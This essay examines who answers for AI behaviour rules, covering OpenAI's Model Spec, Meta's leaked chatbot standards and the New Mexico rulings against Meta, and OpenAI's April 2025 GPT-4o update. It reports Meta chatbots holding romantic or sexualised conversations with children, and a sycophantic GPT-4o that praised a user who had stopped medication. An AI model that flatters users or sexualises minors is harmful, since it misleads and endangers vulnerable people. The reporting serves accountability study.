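# Who Is Responsible When a Committee Approves Harmful AI Behaviour Rules

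## What AI behaviour rules are and what it means to answer for them

AI behaviour rules, also called a behaviour specification, are a company's written statement of what its AI model should, may and must not do. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Some companies keep their rules internal.

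Staff from several departments, such as legal, policy, safety and engineering, commonly approve such rules together. Companies also use this process, called cross-functional approval, for the launch of new models. It brings in knowledge that no one person has, but it makes it hard to say who should answer when a rule leads to harm, because every department agreed to the text and none decided alone. Ministries, car makers, shipping firms and banks faced the same difficulty long before chatbots existed.

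### What the rules contain

The strictest rules are prohibitions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) places these, including the ban on helping with biological or nuclear weapons, at a level called "root". Neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override them. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should do nothing. Rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by the user's age, rank below root, followed by developers' instructions and then users' instructions.

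Most of the document sets defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Context alone can override the weakest defaults. For example, a user who wants the model to talk like a realistic pirate has in effect waived the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness is a stronger default that only an explicit instruction can override.

These rules also come with worked examples, each a short request with an acceptable and an unacceptable reply. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reproduces one in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. In the acceptable reply, the assistant starts on the plan, while in the unacceptable one it first asks the user to weigh the ethics of selling tobacco. Such examples matter for accountability because anyone who approves one has accepted a particular reply in advance, whereas two departments can agree to "be helpful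 and avoid harm" and still picture different replies.

Anthropic relies more on general principles. Its 2023 constitution was a list that drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift in the January 2026 version from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. That version still has some absolute limits, including a ban on meaningful help with bioweapons attacks. A more general text leaves more of the real decision to the people who train and test the model.

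The texts also change often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions of the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The October revision extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and the December one added principles for users aged 13 to 17. So the question of who approved the rules can only be answered for a particular version.

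### How a rule becomes behaviour

Approving the rules does not itself change the model, so engineers have to train the behaviour into it. One common method uses human raters. The company gives the raters written instructions that draw on the rules and shows them several replies to the same request. The raters mark the better ones, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of reply they preferred.

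Fortune explains that in Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own replies against the written principles during training. Azar reports that Anthropic also uses the constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank replies.

The next step is testing. In March 2026 OpenAI released test scenarios meant to cover as many statements in the Model Spec as possible with few examples. Somebody has to read the results of such tests and decide whether the model is fit to launch. The company can still withdraw the model after launch. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model that was meant to improve the length of replies. It did so less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

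At each of these steps between the approved text and the reply a user gets, someone has to interpret the rule. They can turn a careful rule into a sloppy instruction for raters, and the people who signed the rule may never see that instruction.

### Harm that a rule permits and harm that happens despite it

Sometimes a model harms a person by doing what its rules allow. For example, Meta's internal standards at one time let its chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. In such cases, the engineers and raters may have done their jobs perfectly. The harm traces back to a document with a version, a date and a set of people who approved it. One can ask those people whether they foresaw such replies and why they accepted them.

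In other cases the model misbehaves even though the rules forbid it. For example, it might state the wrong dose of a medicine, which OpenAI lists among "execution errors". Nobody approved that reply, and the people who approved the rule can fairly say they prohibited it. The useful questions are whether the tests included similar requests, what they showed, who judged the results good enough to launch, and how long the company took to notice the problem.

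AI companies expect their models to break the rules sometimes. OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version of the text or accidentally teach the model something contrary to the rules, and it cannot cover every situation that users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave wrongly elsewhere. In addition, OpenAI writes the rules to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of the present. A person who approves a launch therefore accepts a gap between the rules and the model's behaviour, and can be asked how large a gap they accepted and in which areas.

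Companies can excuse failures by saying that software always has bugs. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because these systems are statistical and some error is unavoidable. It gives the hypothetical example of a skin cancer detection system that is right 94 per cent of the time. Its developers can describe any single wrong diagnosis as one of the expected errors. That description may be accurate, but it omits the person who decided that 94 per cent was good enough for patients.

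The harms that behaviour rules permit can change. When training has taught a model something contrary to the Model Spec, OpenAI treats it as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the text. If it changes the text, a malfunction becomes permitted behaviour, and whoever approves the change takes on a responsibility that nobody had before. Defaults also complicate responsibility, because a developer may have overridden the one that would have prevented the harm. OpenAI argues that a public text helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". That seems right, so when a company keeps its rules secret, an injured person often cannot tell whom to question.

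### Four senses of "responsible"

An invented case helps separate some words that people often use interchangeably. A company adopts a rule that when a user asks how to come off sleeping pills, its assistant may give a week-by-week schedule and need not send the user to a doctor first. A product manager drafts the rule, and the safety, legal, policy and engineering teams all approve it. A user follows a schedule from the assistant, comes off the pills too fast and has a seizure.

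*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to the outcome. An engineer wrote the training examples that taught the model to hand out schedules, and without them the user would not have got one. The engineer therefore helped to cause the seizure, as did the product manager and others. But few people would blame the engineer, who knew nothing about sleeping pills and had good reason to trust the safety department.

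*Moral responsibility* means being open to blame or praise for an act or its result. In this story, the safety reviewer bears the most, having read reports of seizures, worried that raising them would delay the launch, and signed.

A person is *answerable* for a decision if others can identify them, they must explain the decision to someone entitled to ask, and they may face consequences. The company's procedures require the head of policy to explain all behaviour rules to the board. The head of policy never saw the seizure reports and may be blameless, but the board can still demand an explanation and dismiss the head of policy if it is poor.

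*Liability* means being open to a legal penalty or an order to pay compensation. A court might well order the company to pay the user and make no order against any employee, since the law in many countries makes employers pay for harm their staff cause at work.

The definition of "answerable" follows Mark Bovens's well-known account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article about the European Union. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum", such as a court, parliament, auditor or superior. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor need not actually be punished, but Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information.

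This is a demanding test for AI companies. OpenAI calls the Model Spec "a transparency and accountability tool" and invites public comment on it. Bovens holds that transparency can give a forum information but does not create one, and that consulting people before a decision is different from answering to them afterwards. Members of the public can read the Model Spec and object to it, but publication alone does not give them a right to an answer from any particular person.

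Liability also does not replace the other three. People often confuse it with responsibility in general, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, and so overlook answerability. In the sleeping-pill case, the company could compensate the user in full without anyone learning about the reports the safety reviewer had read.

### The problem of many hands

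The invented case is easy because the reader knows what everybody knew and did. Real cases are harder. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to a modern state's decisions that it is difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any one of them. Thompson called this the problem of many hands, which is now its standard name. Philosophers at the time liked to write about a lone leader agonising over a terrible choice. Thompson (2004) complained in *The Problem of Many Hands* that this picture hid how governments really work.

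Thompson adds that the difficulty exists "even in principle". Good minutes would remove only the part of it that comes from a lack of evidence. If the company in the example had kept every email, an investigator would know that the lawyer checked only whether the rule broke the law, and that the engineer checked only whether the model could follow it. How much of the blame belongs to each of them would still be open to dispute.

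Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the problem to large organisations of all kinds, not just governments, with examples that include oil spills and bank failures. Thompson describes a dilemma: blaming individuals means blaming some who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats its members as either all equally guilty or all excused, whatever each of them did.

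Responsibility becomes harder to trace over time. Bovens points out that decisions pass through committees and across many desks, newcomers carry on practices they did not start, and people often leave before anyone can see that their ideas worked badly. He calls the results "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". When a company revises its rules several times a year, the person who wrote a rule may well have left by the time it does harm.

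Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem into computing in a 1996 article, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, and returned to it 26 years later in a paper with Cooper and other colleagues. Nissenbaum argued that the most visible cause of a mishap is often far from where the decision was made. No one person at a software company is in charge of all the choices. Separate teams build separate parts, the parts depend on other people's programs, and hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning involves still more people. One group picks the data, others choose the type of model, train it, select the best version and monitor it after release, and many products rely on a model that another company trained. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing a harm through all these contributions as a technical challenge that people can meet. Behaviour rules add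 another group, the people who approved the text, but this group is small enough to list.

### Roles and forms of approval

When many people contribute to a decision, how hard it is to tell who is responsible depends partly on how the company arranges its approvals. Karimova and LeMay (2026) argue in *When no one is responsible* that organisations often blame individual leaders for major failures that have structural causes. Comparing structures requires names for the roles people play in them.

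The *proposer* drafts a rule or asks for a launch. An *adviser* gives an opinion but cannot approve or refuse. An *approver* takes part in the decision itself, usually by giving a *sign-off*, a recorded statement that the decision may go ahead. A *decision owner* is one named person who has authority to approve or refuse and must explain the decision afterwards. A process always has some kind of proposer but can easily lack a decision owner. The sleeping-pill rule had no decision owner, because the head of policy had to explain it to the board but held only one of the four approvals.

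Approvers can combine their views by *majority vote*. A vote is *pivotal* if changing it would have changed the outcome. If a rule needs *q* votes to pass, each vote in favour is pivotal only if exactly *q* people voted in favour. Suppose there are four departments and a rule needs three votes. If it passes by three to one, all three supporters are pivotal, because any of them could have stopped it by switching. If it passes by four to none, nobody's vote is pivotal. Wider support for a harmful rule can therefore let each supporter say, correctly, that a different vote would have made no difference.

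Under *unanimous consent*, everyone must approve the rules, so each department has a veto and no approver can claim to have been powerless. Approvers can still say they relied on one another. A typical example is a lawyer who assumed that the safety department had checked the medical content.

A *chain of signatures* usually gives each signer the same power to stop a proposal, but they sign one after another. The first may sign without checking carefully because others will look later, and the last may take the earlier approvals as proof that the checking is complete. Signers also often consider only their own speciality. Unless the form states what question each signer considered, the record will show that four departments approved the sleeping-pill schedule when only one had considered its safety.

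The remaining form has *one decider with advisers*. Safety, legal and engineering give their opinions, and the decision owner approves or refuses, even against their advice. Only the decider's choice is pivotal. Lacking a vote does not free advisers from blame, since a safety reviewer who keeps quiet about seizures does as much damage when advising as when signing off. But this form leaves one person to question, and if the advice is in writing, that person cannot later claim not to have known about it.

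Companies mix these forms in practice, and titles can mislead. An "adviser" has a veto in practice if nobody dares to overrule them, while an "approver" who has never refused anything may have little real power. Asking what happens when one person says no helps show who has power. Public descriptions seldom include this. For example, OpenAI writes that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final changes to its Model Spec, which could mean a vote, unanimous consent or a chain of signatures.

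## Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs an assistant called Meta AI and chatbots that play characters. Some people treat these characters as friends or romantic partners. Two sets of decisions about Meta's chatbots are partly public. Several departments approved a rulebook that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Separately, in early 2024, safety staff objected to features of the character chatbots, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly rejected some of their advice.

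### The Content Risk Standards

Meta's chatbot rulebook, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", runs to more than 200 pages. Reuters obtained it and described it in an August 2025 report, which Global News also published as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

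In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, explained that Meta's staff and the contractors who trained its models consulted the document to see whether a given reply was acceptable. A reply was acceptable if it was good enough that nobody would adjust the model because of it, even if it was not "ideal or even preferable".

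In one invented example, an eight-year-old who has taken off a shirt asks for the chatbot's opinion. The standards listed a reply admiring the child's body as acceptable, because a chatbot could describe a child "in terms that evidence their attractiveness". It could not describe a child under 13 in terms suggesting that the child was sexually desirable. Whoever wrote this had thought about where to set the limit, which, as quoted by Reuters, did not cover teenagers.

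Other entries also combined a ban with an exception. Chatbots could not use hate speech, but they could write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. They could produce a false article claiming that a living member of the British royal family had chlamydia, as long as they added that the claim was untrue. If a user asked for a picture of "kids fighting", chatbots could show a boy punching a girl in the face but not one girl impaling another. These distinctions are so fine that whoever drew them probably discussed particular cases.

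Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters she was puzzled that Meta would allow some of this material. She said that letting a user post something offensive is different from producing it. Meta can blame a user for a post on a social network, but a chatbot's messages come from Meta's own software, which in this case Meta trained under rules its staff had approved.

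### Meta's explanation

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He said Meta's policies already banned content that sexualises children, but that the company had enforced them inconsistently. Horwitz understood Meta to be saying that senior people in the policy department had never meant to authorise such language. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a company representative had also described the passages as hypotheticals, not actual policy.

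The examples were hypothetical in that the children's messages were made up. But companies use made-up messages to show raters what to accept, and Horwitz stressed that Meta was using this document to train its model. If a general policy forbids romantic conversations with children but the rulebook a contractor consults allows them, the contractor will follow the rulebook and mark a romantic reply as acceptable.

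It is harder to judge whether the passages were an error, since Stone did not explain what kind of error he meant. A drafter may have added them after the departments had approved the rest, in which case the approvers would be blameless and the earlier drafts would prove it. Some approvers may instead have signed a 200-page document without reading every example. Their approval would still count, but it would have been useless as a check, and one could ask each department what it had read. The approvers may also have read the examples and thought them tolerable. "Error" would then mean only that the company now regrets its decision, and the people who made it should be able to give their reasons.

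A drafting mistake seems the least likely explanation. The passage about attractiveness came with a justification and a limit. It also stayed in the document after The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots took part in sexual role play with users of all ages and that some of them played sexualised underage characters. Meta removed the passages only in August, after Reuters asked about them. Stone acknowledged that Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters flagged, and the company declined to release the updated document. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey contrasted the explanation of an error with the reported approval by so many departments and called the matter "inexplicable".

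### The product decisions of early 2024

Meta released its character chatbots, also called AI companions, in early 2024. Most of what the public knows about the arguments inside the company comes from a lawsuit by Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general. Torrez sued Meta in December 2023, before the companions existed, for failing to protect children from sexual material and sexual approaches on Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that chatbots fell outside the case. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reported that Torrez won that dispute at a hearing on 7 November 2025, so Meta had to hand over chatbot records.

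*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a court filing that quotes internal emails and messages and became public on 26 January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of Meta's child safety policy, objected to a product that would let adults create romantic characters under the age of 18, which Sinha did not think was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual conversations might become the main thing teenagers used the companions for, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

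Zuckerberg's view is less clear. In February 2024 an employee, whose name is redacted in the filing, reported that Zuckerberg was said to believe that Meta should block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers, and that adults should not be able to use under-18 characters for romance. If this is accurate, he agreed with Sinha and Davis on the point they had raised.

A summary of a meeting on 20 February has a different emphasis. According to it, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the matter around "general principles of choice and non-censorship", thought Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed", and wanted to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. The two accounts are compatible if Zuckerberg wanted a few firm prohibitions and looser rules for everything else. Neither account settles what a chatbot should do when a 15-year-old wants a romantic but non-explicit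 conversation.

In March, two employees wrote to each other that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that people under 18 would be allowed to use, so romance with teenagers was apparently a planned feature. The Content Risk Standards made a similar distinction between romantic and explicitly sexual talk, but Reuters' account of the filing does not connect the standards to these discussions. The plan makes it harder to believe that permission for romance with minors was an accident, though it does not explain why anyone extended that permission to an eight-year-old.

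In the same exchange, one employee wrote that they had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". Managers who cite a chief executive's decision may be reporting it accurately, or they may be exaggerating a passing remark because it suits them. A written decision with reasons would have let the safety staff tell which, and point out anything Zuckerberg had overlooked.

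The evidence about the objectors is stronger than the evidence about Zuckerberg because Sinha, Davis and Clegg wrote their objections themselves. The documents in the filing include no message or memo by Zuckerberg. His views are reported by the employee whose name is redacted, the meeting summary and an employee's account of what managers had claimed. The state's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations may be true, but these documents support it only secondhand.

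Meta disputes the state's reading. Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" and argued that even the selected documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not create under-18 characters for romance. His account matches the February message but does not answer the claim about parental controls. Stone also concedes an important point by assuming, as the state does, that Zuckerberg was the person giving directions.

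In October 2025, Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters, a protection that Zuckerberg had reportedly refused earlier. In January 2026, the week before the filing became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. The Decoder reported that Meta had also updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers. In a statement printed by Engadget, Meta presented the suspension as a way of keeping its promise to parents, and did not mention that its staff had asked for parental controls two years earlier.

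### Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Hawley (2025) announced an investigation in a letter to Zuckerberg dated 15 August 2025, the day after Reuters published its report. The subcommittee intended to learn who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct they allowed.

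The letter came with a list of documents to produce by 19 September. On the question of who decided, Hawley asked for papers showing the "decision trail" for removing or revising any part of the standards. They were to establish:

- who decided on the change, when and why
- whom Meta notified
- what changes it actually made across its products.

This request is narrower than the stated aim, because Meta could meet it by identifying whoever deleted the passages in August 2025, without naming anyone who had approved them. Hawley's other demands could fill the gap. He also asked for every draft, marked-up copy and final version of the standards, along with safety reviews that mentioned minors and any material prepared for senior leaders about the risks. Drafts with comments would probably show who proposed the wording about children and whether anybody objected.

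Zuckerberg declined to testify before the subcommittee. At a hearing in September, three parents described what had happened to their children after using chatbots. On 18 September, Senator Josh Hawley sent wider requests to Meta, Google, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI, a company that makes chatbot characters (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). Meta's answer to the first letter was due the next day.

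As far as the public record shows, no one who approved the standards has been named. Reuters identified the approvers only by three departments and one job title, chief ethicist. Hawley's letters and the later judgment in New Mexico add no names. Meta's public replies describe the removal of text but mention no disciplinary action. The job title narrows the search to whoever held it at the time, but Reuters did not report when the standards were approved or what the chief ethicist had been asked to check. It would be unfair to blame that person for a particular example on this evidence.

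### The New Mexico verdict and what followed

The New Mexico case went to trial in February 2026. On 24 March the jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act, by making misleading statements and taking unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The penalty was $375 million. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) explains how the jury calculated it. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 in New Mexico would not have used Meta's platforms if they had been properly informed of the risks. They settled on 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each.

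Meta said it would appeal. Ortutay and Huamani (2026), in *Yes, Mark Zuckerberg's social media products are harmful for children*, put the company's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the penalty was less than 0.2% of that amount.

The verdict concerned what Meta had told the public about its social networks. Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*, reports that jurors considered whether statements by Zuckerberg, Davis and the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, had misled users. They also went through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly failed to disclose, including how badly it enforced its ban on users under 13 and how much content about teenage suicide its platforms carried. Chatbots are not among the items Lee mentions, and they do not appear in the summary of the claims in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing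 by the attorney general's office. It would therefore be wrong to cite the $375 million as a penalty for the Content Risk Standards. The jury did not rule on whether those rules were lawful or who was to blame for them.

Davis had supported blocking underage romantic characters within the company, but was also one of three executives whose public assurances about safety the jury examined. A head of safety can lose an argument in private and still have to speak for the company in public, and customers won't know about the disagreement.

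Chatbots came up more directly in the second part of the trial, which Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard without a jury in May 2026. On 6 August, Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. The judge cited evidence from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualised conversations.

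Meta expressed surprise that teenagers did not use its chatbots as instructed, after spending much of the trial describing how they get round its safety tools. Judge Biedscheid was unconvinced and considered such misuse "reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to prevent adults there from using chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor.

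A court has now forbidden, in one state, something that Meta's rulebook had allowed. But the judge reasoned that users misuse chatbots and that Meta should have foreseen it. The ruling's passages on chatbots do not mention the Content Risk Standards, which allowed romantic replies to children even when no one was misusing the chatbot. These passages therefore treat the harm as something Meta failed to prevent, and do not address the people who had approved such replies in advance.

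Biedscheid also ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to treat and prevent harm to young people's mental health, which brought the total to $942 million. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, compares the fund payment to paying for an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's penalty punished past conduct. Meta Platforms, Inc. was the only defendant, so no employee had to pay in either part of the case.

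The order's restrictions last five years, but that period is paused during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Meta must report on its compliance twice a year. The judge refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor because the state had described the monitor's task too vaguely. If Meta does not comply, the state can return to court. PBS NewsHour notes that the new safety measures protect only children in New Mexico, that Meta has no deadline for introducing them and that the company intends to appeal.

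Biedscheid required Meta to name an individual only as a contact for the state investigators who deal with internet crimes against children. Meta must always have someone in this role, with a current phone number and email address. It does not have to name anyone for the chatbot restrictions, although a 2019 federal order already requires Zuckerberg to certify Meta's compliance on privacy.

Torrez has continued to press for new laws, and Fortune (2026) reported in August that the attorney general was working with state lawmakers on two bills that would also cover AI and chatbots. Meta has since reached another settlement over the protection of children. Torrez called it "real progress", but Fortune (2026) noted that New Mexico was still the only place where a court had decided what Meta owes children.

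### Who held which role

The public evidence about the rulebook and about the companions has different gaps.

| | Content Risk Standards | AI companions, early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed | Unknown | The generative AI group built the product; who first suggested romance for minors is unknown |
| Who advised | Unknown | Sinha, Davis and Clegg, all of whom raised objections |
| Who could refuse | Unknown whether each department had a veto | Zuckerberg, as both the state and Meta describe events; the generative AI group's leaders refused parental controls in his name |
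| Who signed | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist | No signature has become public |
| What was recorded | The text and the approving departments | Emails, messages and a meeting summary, with nothing by Zuckerberg |
| Who bore consequences | Meta, through public criticism and Hawley's inquiry; no known penalty for any approver | Meta, through court restrictions; no known penalty for any individual |

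Most of the people the public can now name are those who objected. Anyone can read what Sinha thought of underage romantic characters in January 2024, but the staff who approved a romantic reply to an eight-year-old remain anonymous. This is partly because the lawsuit happened to bring out emails about the companions. It also reflects how Meta recorded its decisions, since individuals wrote the objections while Reuters described the approval as coming from departments. A cautious employee might conclude that joining a group approval is safer than objecting alone.

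It is also unclear whether the objectors had any say over the rulebook. Reuters' article does not list safety staff among the approvers, but in the interview with Hendrix, Horwitz spoke of guidelines written by Meta's "policy, safety, legal and ethics staff". If Sinha and Davis saw the passages about children, it matters whether they objected again. If they did not see them, Meta left its child safety specialists out of a decision about how chatbots should talk to children. Advisers in their position can say that they had no power to decide, but philosophers disagree about how much that excuses them.

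Zuckerberg comes closest to being a decision owner, at least for the companions. He was identifiable, and his subordinates treated his decisions as final. But the state has cited no document in which he gave his reasons, and he declined a Senate subcommittee's invitation to explain. Within Meta, he would answer to the company's board, which he chairs.

Meta could settle much of this from its own files. The drafts of the standards would show who wrote the passages about children and when. The approval record presumably includes the names of the people who approved the standards for each department, and someone at the 20 February meeting could say whether Zuckerberg ruled on parental controls there or elsewhere.

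## OpenAI and Anthropic: approval by many and a named author

Meta's rulebook became public through a leak, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules themselves. OpenAI says many people write and approve its rules, while Anthropic names a primary author.

### How OpenAI changes its Model Spec

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications and global affairs have given their views. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" then approves the final version. In its March 2026 account of this process, OpenAI argues that nobody can keep in mind everything a model does, how training produced it and how it affects the world. It says that having many contributors and reviewers can improve the text and give more confidence in it.

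OpenAI's argument is plausible as a claim about knowledge. Someone who understands training may not know how a suicidal teenager writes or what consumer law requires. But approval also involves authority, and people often hold authority over things they only partly understand. A finance minister may not have mastered every line of a budget, but parliament still expects the minister to defend it. A decision owner for the Model Spec would have to consult the right specialists, choose between them when they disagreed, and give reasons afterwards. OpenAI's argument shows that this person would need a lot of advice, but it doesn't show that the company can do without a decision owner.

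One could object that naming a person would then be a formality, and that they would take the blame for harms they could not have foreseen. It would be unfair to judge the decision owner by results alone, but less unfair to judge them by what advice they received and what they did with it.

OpenAI calls it a "pleasant surprise" that real consensus is often possible, especially when staff write down the trade-offs precisely. If the legal and product departments still disagree after doing so, either someone settles the matter or the old rule stays, and OpenAI does not explain which. Whoever settles such disputes is the closest thing to a decision owner, but outsiders may never notice them because they seldom have to act.

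The approvers may also decide less than it seems. OpenAI describes much of the drafting as "translation" of existing work on behaviour, safety and policy into simpler, more consistent text. It also revises the Model Spec when "higher-level constraints or commitments change". In such cases someone has already made the important choice elsewhere, and the approvers only check that the wording matches it, so they could later say truthfully that they had approved only the wording.

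### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts that when one user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

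The Model Spec already discouraged this with the instruction "don't be sycophantic", and it compared a good assistant to a firm sounding board rather than a sponge that doles out praise. The people who approved that rule had asked for the right behaviour. The failure came later, in training, testing and the decision to launch.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI also added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It initially judged that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. But each change had looked beneficial on its own, so every team involved could say that its work had tested well.

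OpenAI then put the combined model through four kinds of check, which it described a week after the launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details of how the update fared.

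| Check | What it examined | Could it block a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | OpenAI does not describe it as blocking | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | How the model felt in use, and whether it fitted the Model Spec | Not formally | Some testers felt that something was off |
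| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial with a small share of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | OpenAI does not describe it as blocking | Users liked it |

None of OpenAI's blocking tests measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made their work part of the launch process. It had therefore adopted a rule without arranging for anyone to check before each launch whether the model followed it. A company could avoid this by requiring every new rule to come with a test and a person to run it.

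Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial preferred this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. This return rate had become an important measure for the product team. But a chatbot that flatters people may well score higher on both counts, so the trial's good results could not rule out the flattery that the Model Spec warned about.

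The experts on Model Behavior, the team that looks after ChatGPT's tone, did better. They ran what the company calls a "vibe check", and one member told the reporters that HH had seemed off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees recalled that the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. The company writes that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, that some testers worried more about tone and style, and that some found the behaviour "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people deciding on the launch. The difference matters for blame because overruling specialists who correctly named the fault is much harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease, which is a forgivable misjudgement.

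OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update, despite good test results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". Put this way, the launch would go ahead unless the doubters could make a strong enough case, with only their impressions to set against the other side's numbers. The company launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

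The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

That earlier version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged on X that more than one recent update had made ChatGPT "sycophant-y". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version to preserve improvements in maths, science and coding. So within days of the mistake, someone decided to keep hundreds of millions of people on a model with a milder form of the same fault. This decision attracted far less attention than the first.

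### Who decided to launch

OpenAI writes "we decided to launch the model" and lists itself as the author of the explanation. The account is unusually frank about what went wrong. Simon Willison, a software developer who had found the company's first statement thin, praised the account for resembling a good report on a system outage. But such reports usually focus on causes, and OpenAI explains how the reward signals interacted without saying who weighed the testers' doubts against the trial.

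Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. They do not report that he gave the final approval, and someone else may have approved the release. They write that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but a person had to treat those metrics as decisive. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, comes closer to identifying who decided by writing that OpenAI gave the tests and trials more weight than the experts' judgment.

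Two OpenAI employees publicly explained parts of the episode under their own names. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback, and Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed an instruction that accompanied the launch. Neither claimed to have approved the update. In July 2025, technologists who had all been US government officials were still asking, in a Georgetown Law brief, how the approval had worked and who was accountable for it. Reporting since then has not provided an answer.

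The company promised several changes:

- to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch
- to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good
- to add tests for sycophancy
- to let some volunteers try certain updates early
- to announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

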